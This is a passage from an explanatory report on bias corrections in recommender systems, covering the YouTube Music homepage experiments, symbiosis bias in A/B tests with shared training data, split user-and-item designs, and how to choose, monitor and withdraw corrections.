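Ranganathan and colleagues compared six changes and one combination against the unmodified homepage. The aim was to increase exposure for new releases (songs and albums no more than seven days old) and for music of any age that a listener had never played on the service. Each version reached millions of visitors a day for two weeks, except the combination, which had only one week of data. The service's ranking model retrains continuously on the past four weeks of what listeners saw and did.

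The changes were:

- **Recency boost:** multiply the scores of new releases just before ranking.
- **Spread by release age:** lower some items so that the page mixes music of different ages.
- **Recent data count more:** give the latest days more weight in training.
- **Position-bias tower:** learn the effects of position and type of device separately, then drop that part when ranking.
- **Uncertainty boost:** multiply scores by an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty.
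- **Uncertainty in training:** give uncertain examples more weight in training, but leave the ranking step alone.

An extra output on the model, called a *head*, produced the uncertainty estimates. The researchers also tested a version that had this head but did not use its estimates. In the table, parentheses mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change | New releases, first day | New releases, seven days | Novel music | Artist diversity | Homepage engagement | Repetition |
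|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency boost | (−0.74%) | (−0.72%) | (−0.26%) | (−0.09%) | −0.28% | −0.32% |
| Spread by release age | (+1.15%) | (+0.38%) | (−0.06%) | −1.17% | (+0.05%) | +0.22% |
| Recent data count more | (−3.33%) | (−0.87%) | +0.91% | −0.27% | (+0.07%) | (0.00%) |
| Position-bias tower | (+0.37%) | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | (−0.04%) | −0.53% |
| Unused uncertainty head | +5.32% | +1.87% | (+0.29%) | (+0.02%) | (−0.05%) | −0.11% |
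| Uncertainty boost | +7.75% | +3.30% | (+0.01%) | −0.95% | (−0.05%) | −0.94% |
| Uncertainty in training | +4.33% | (+0.77%) | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% | −0.23% |
| Tower and uncertainty in training | (+2.00%) | −3.41% | +2.92% | +0.90% | −0.43% | −0.48% |

The first three columns of figures show changes in engagement, and a fall in repetition is an improvement. The trial found 27 significant results in 48 comparisons, whereas two or three would look significant by chance if nothing worked.

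The recency boost made new releases appear on screen much more often for a few days, but the gain then disappeared. Ranganathan and colleagues give two causes. The boosted songs didn't attract enough clicks to match their extra appearances, and the model learned this when it retrained. The homepage also has rules that demote items people have seen too often without clicking, and these rules react faster than the model. The trial didn't test the two causes separately. If the boosted version supplied only a small part of the shared model's data, retraining alone could hardly have cancelled the boost so quickly, so the demotion rules probably account for much of the early drop. Either way, a test that ended after two days would have overstated the benefit.

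The tower worked as intended. The least-shown fifth of items received 9.2 per cent more impressions, and the share going to the top 1 per cent fell more than under any other single change. But engagement with new releases fell, because new songs by famous artists had benefited from the same popularity bias. Dropping the tower also changed the scale of the predictions, so engineers would have had to adjust other parts of the service that relied on the old scale.

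Boosting uncertain items gave the largest gain for new releases, raising first-day engagement by 7.75 per cent. But adding the head without using its output in the ranking raised it by 5.32 per cent. The boost itself may therefore account for only about 2.4 percentage points of the gain, and the two results' margins of error overlap. The boost does seem to have caused the loss of artist diversity and most of the fall in repetition, since the unused head had little effect on either. Compared with the unused head, giving uncertain examples more weight in training may have added nothing for new releases.

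Ranganathan and colleagues have no firm explanation for the unused head's effect. Adding a task to training may have changed the balance among the model's existing tasks or made the model less likely to fit noise. Learning about uncertainty may also have improved the parts of the model that all tasks share. They don't recommend an unused head as a remedy, but any team that tests an uncertainty boost should include a version with one. Otherwise, the team may credit exploration with a gain that had another cause.

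Combining the tower with uncertainty in training spread popularity more widely than either change alone. However, the first-day gain for new releases was no longer significant, the seven-day loss remained, and the gain in novel music was smaller than with the tower alone.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misjudges these corrections

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. This works well for a new button colour but badly for a change whose main benefit comes through retraining, because both versions usually learn from the same pool of data.

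Suppose the recipe site tests an exploration rule on 1 per cent of its visitors. New recipes make up 10 per cent of what these visitors see, compared with 2 per cent for everyone else. The test group supplies only about 1 per cent of the data, so new recipes make up 2.08 per cent of the showings in the shared pool. If the site launched the rule for everyone, they would make up 10 per cent. Visitors in the test group therefore experience the full downside of seeing unproven recipes, but the model learns hardly anything extra from their visits. The little it does learn also improves the old version's recommendations, so the benefit doesn't show up when the site compares the two groups.

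The YouTube Music trial had this limitation too. Its models were too large to train on one group's data alone, so the two-week results include the immediate downside of exploration but probably little of the improvement that could come from training on the data it collected.

The company wants to know the *global treatment effect*, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines as the difference between giving everyone the new algorithm and giving everyone the old one. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the error from shared data *symbiosis bias*. In the worst cases they simulated, estimates of how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations were almost ten times too high, because one algorithm benefited from the other's exploration.

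They also found signs of the problem in a live test on a large recommender. Users in some countries saw more recently published content, while other countries kept the old version. Among the latter, countries whose tastes overlapped more with the treated countries also started engaging more with recent content. This fits the idea that the shared model had learned from the treated countries, but the overlap was not random, so other similarities between the countries could have contributed.

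Brennan and colleagues simulated three ways to reduce the leak:

| Design | What the company separates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar users | Whole groups, such as countries, get one version | Tastes still overlap between groups, and estimates are less precise |
| Separate data | Each version trains only on its own users' behaviour | Both versions have less to learn from, and one may suffer more |
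| Separate users and items | Each version also has its own part of the catalogue | Each version has fewer items to recommend as well as less data |

All three reduced the average error. In the main comparison, splitting both users and items worked best. Grouping similar users worked least well, but it avoided the new errors that come from smaller datasets and catalogues. The ranking of the designs depended on which algorithms the researchers compared.

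### Splitting the users and the items together

Su and colleagues used the third design to test whether exploration helps more videos succeed. They gave each version an equal share of users and of videos, such as 5 per cent of each, because if 5 per cent of users had to explore the whole catalogue, each video would get only a twentieth of the exploration it would get after a full launch. They usually assigned all of a creator's videos to the same version, so that the creator's success under one version did not spill over into the other.

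The exploring version reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions it received afterwards, to avoid mistaking the extra exposure for success. Over seven days, 119 per cent more videos passed 100 further positive reactions than in the version without reserved places, and 58 per cent more passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50 per cent more passed each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million. The gap kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that caught on.

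Having more successful videos may not make viewers happier, so the researchers tested the link by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and was larger when they hid more videos. The researchers infer that adding discoverable videos would have the opposite effect. This inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding videos at random removes some proven favourites, whereas exploration adds unproven videos.

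Su and colleagues tested the learning benefit more directly in a separate three-month experiment. They trained one model on data from an exploring system and another on data from the usual system, then used each model in the same ranking system, without any exploration. Users were significantly more satisfied with the model that had learned from exploration, and its advantage was still growing at the end. Because neither group's ranking system was exploring, the difference must have come from the training data.

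Even in an ordinary test, with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each group, the 128-number method raised the number of satisfied daily users over six weeks. It also increased positive reactions to new videos by between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. In a test that split both users and videos, about 5 per cent more videos passed each of the 100 and 1,000 thresholds. So exploration need not make viewers less satisfied at first, although this gentler method helped unknown videos far less than reserved places did.

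Newer work explores sharing only some of the data. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, studied a company that bids for advertising space. Their new model trains on each of the old model's records only if it would have made a similar choice of advertisement and a similar bid. In one set of simulations, they measured how far each version's choices differed from those of a model that had served all the traffic. The difference was 6.61 with fully shared data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 with the best filters, which kept about a fifth of the old model's records.

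Their live test also favoured filtering. The goal was to match the cost per click of a reference model trained only on its own data, so lower costs counted as errors. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 20.02 for the filtered version, 9.73 for the version with fully shared data and 10.74 for the one with fully separate data. But the test covered one advertiser for three days, and the reference's plausible range ran from 13.33 to 32.16. A recommendation site could try the same idea by keeping only old records in which the new model would have shown the item in roughly the same place, though this risks discarding the records that show what the new model gets wrong.

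### How much of the evidence comes from live systems

Few researchers have tested a correction through several rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a correction in a live system or a simulation with repeated model updates. Fourteen used only simulation, seven only live A/B tests, and three both. They cite an earlier survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used only stored data, without updating the model.

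Seven of the ten studies with live tests reported only performance measures such as click rates, so they don't show whether exposure became fairer or more varied. Any live test whose versions share training data also has the flaw that Brennan and colleagues describe. Stoecker and colleagues searched only a few databases and may have missed some work, but the wider survey suggests that the shortage is real.

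*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* argues that designers should treat a recommender like a heating system with a thermostat: measure the result, compare it with a target and keep adjusting. A correction applied once can fail because the loop that caused the problem keeps running. The recency boost on YouTube Music is an example. A controller for the recipe site might follow this rule:

next week's boost = this week's boost + (target share − measured share)

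If the target for new recipes is 10 per cent of exposure and they get only 4 per cent with a boost of 20 per cent, the controller raises the next week's boost to 26 per cent. If retraining then weakens the boost, the controller raises it again. This keeps exposure on target but does not make the new recipes any better. If the effect of each change takes several weeks to appear, the controller may also raise the boost too far.

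The paper supports its argument with deliberately simple simulations. One starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. At each step, members of the smaller group have a 40 per cent chance of getting a recommendation that keeps them on the service, compared with 50 per cent for the larger group. Newcomers replace the users who leave and tend to resemble those who stayed, so the smaller group shrinks to a small fraction of the population. In another simulation, mixing in random content kept users' opinions from drifting to extremes but reduced engagement. The paper suggests that a ranking could lose less engagement by guaranteeing each type of content a minimum of exposure and choosing the most relevant items of that type. These simulations show why a fixed correction may not last, but engineers can't use them to decide how large a boost to apply.

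### Choosing a correction and deciding whether to keep it

If the logs contain enough clicks but position distorts them, the clicks can be reweighted or the position effect modeled. An item with hardly any evidence in the logs needs to be shown to more people.

| What the records show | Correction to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The same items get far more clicks in higher places | Inverse propensity weighting or a position-bias tower | Items that change places, preferably at random |
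| New or obscure items have too few showings for a reliable prediction | Uncertainty-driven exploration or reserved places | Enough visitors to give each item a fair trial |
| An urgent item needs attention for a few days | A boost to its served score | No need for a lasting effect |
| Items that win clicks leave people dissatisfied | A different objective | A measure of satisfaction that does not depend on clicks |

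When the position effect is distorted, weighting is easier to inspect than a tower because an engineer can check each slot's attention estimate against a small sample of randomly ordered pages. A tower can account for other influences, such as device type, but it needs closer monitoring. Hager and colleagues advise checking whether the model's prediction errors are related to where the old system placed items.

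After launch, the site should plot the results by day, since a two-week average can hide a boost that has already faded. It should count successes after an item's extra exposure ends, as Su and colleagues did, and track how many items from a fixed set still get any exposure after each retraining. Surveys and return visits over several months can show whether users benefit. If the site has enough traffic to train two models properly, it can compare these figures with those from a small group of users who keep the old ranking, served by a separately trained model.

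The team should write down its conditions for withdrawal before it sees the results. The recipe site might decide to keep exploration only if, after three months, at least 20 per cent more recipes reach 100 likes without further help and surveyed satisfaction has fallen by no more than 1 per cent. A drop in total clicks should not be enough to end the trial, because some of the lost clicks may have come from the loop itself. Facebook had this problem when it used MSI to judge a change to MSI. Better reasons to stop are a fall in satisfaction that persists after the first weeks, or a boost that no longer has an effect and only complicates the system.

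The effects of a correction stay in the training data after a site switches it off. A model that learns from the past four weeks, like the one at YouTube Music, will keep learning from the corrected rankings for another four weeks, so the site can't judge the effect of switching off the correction until at least then.
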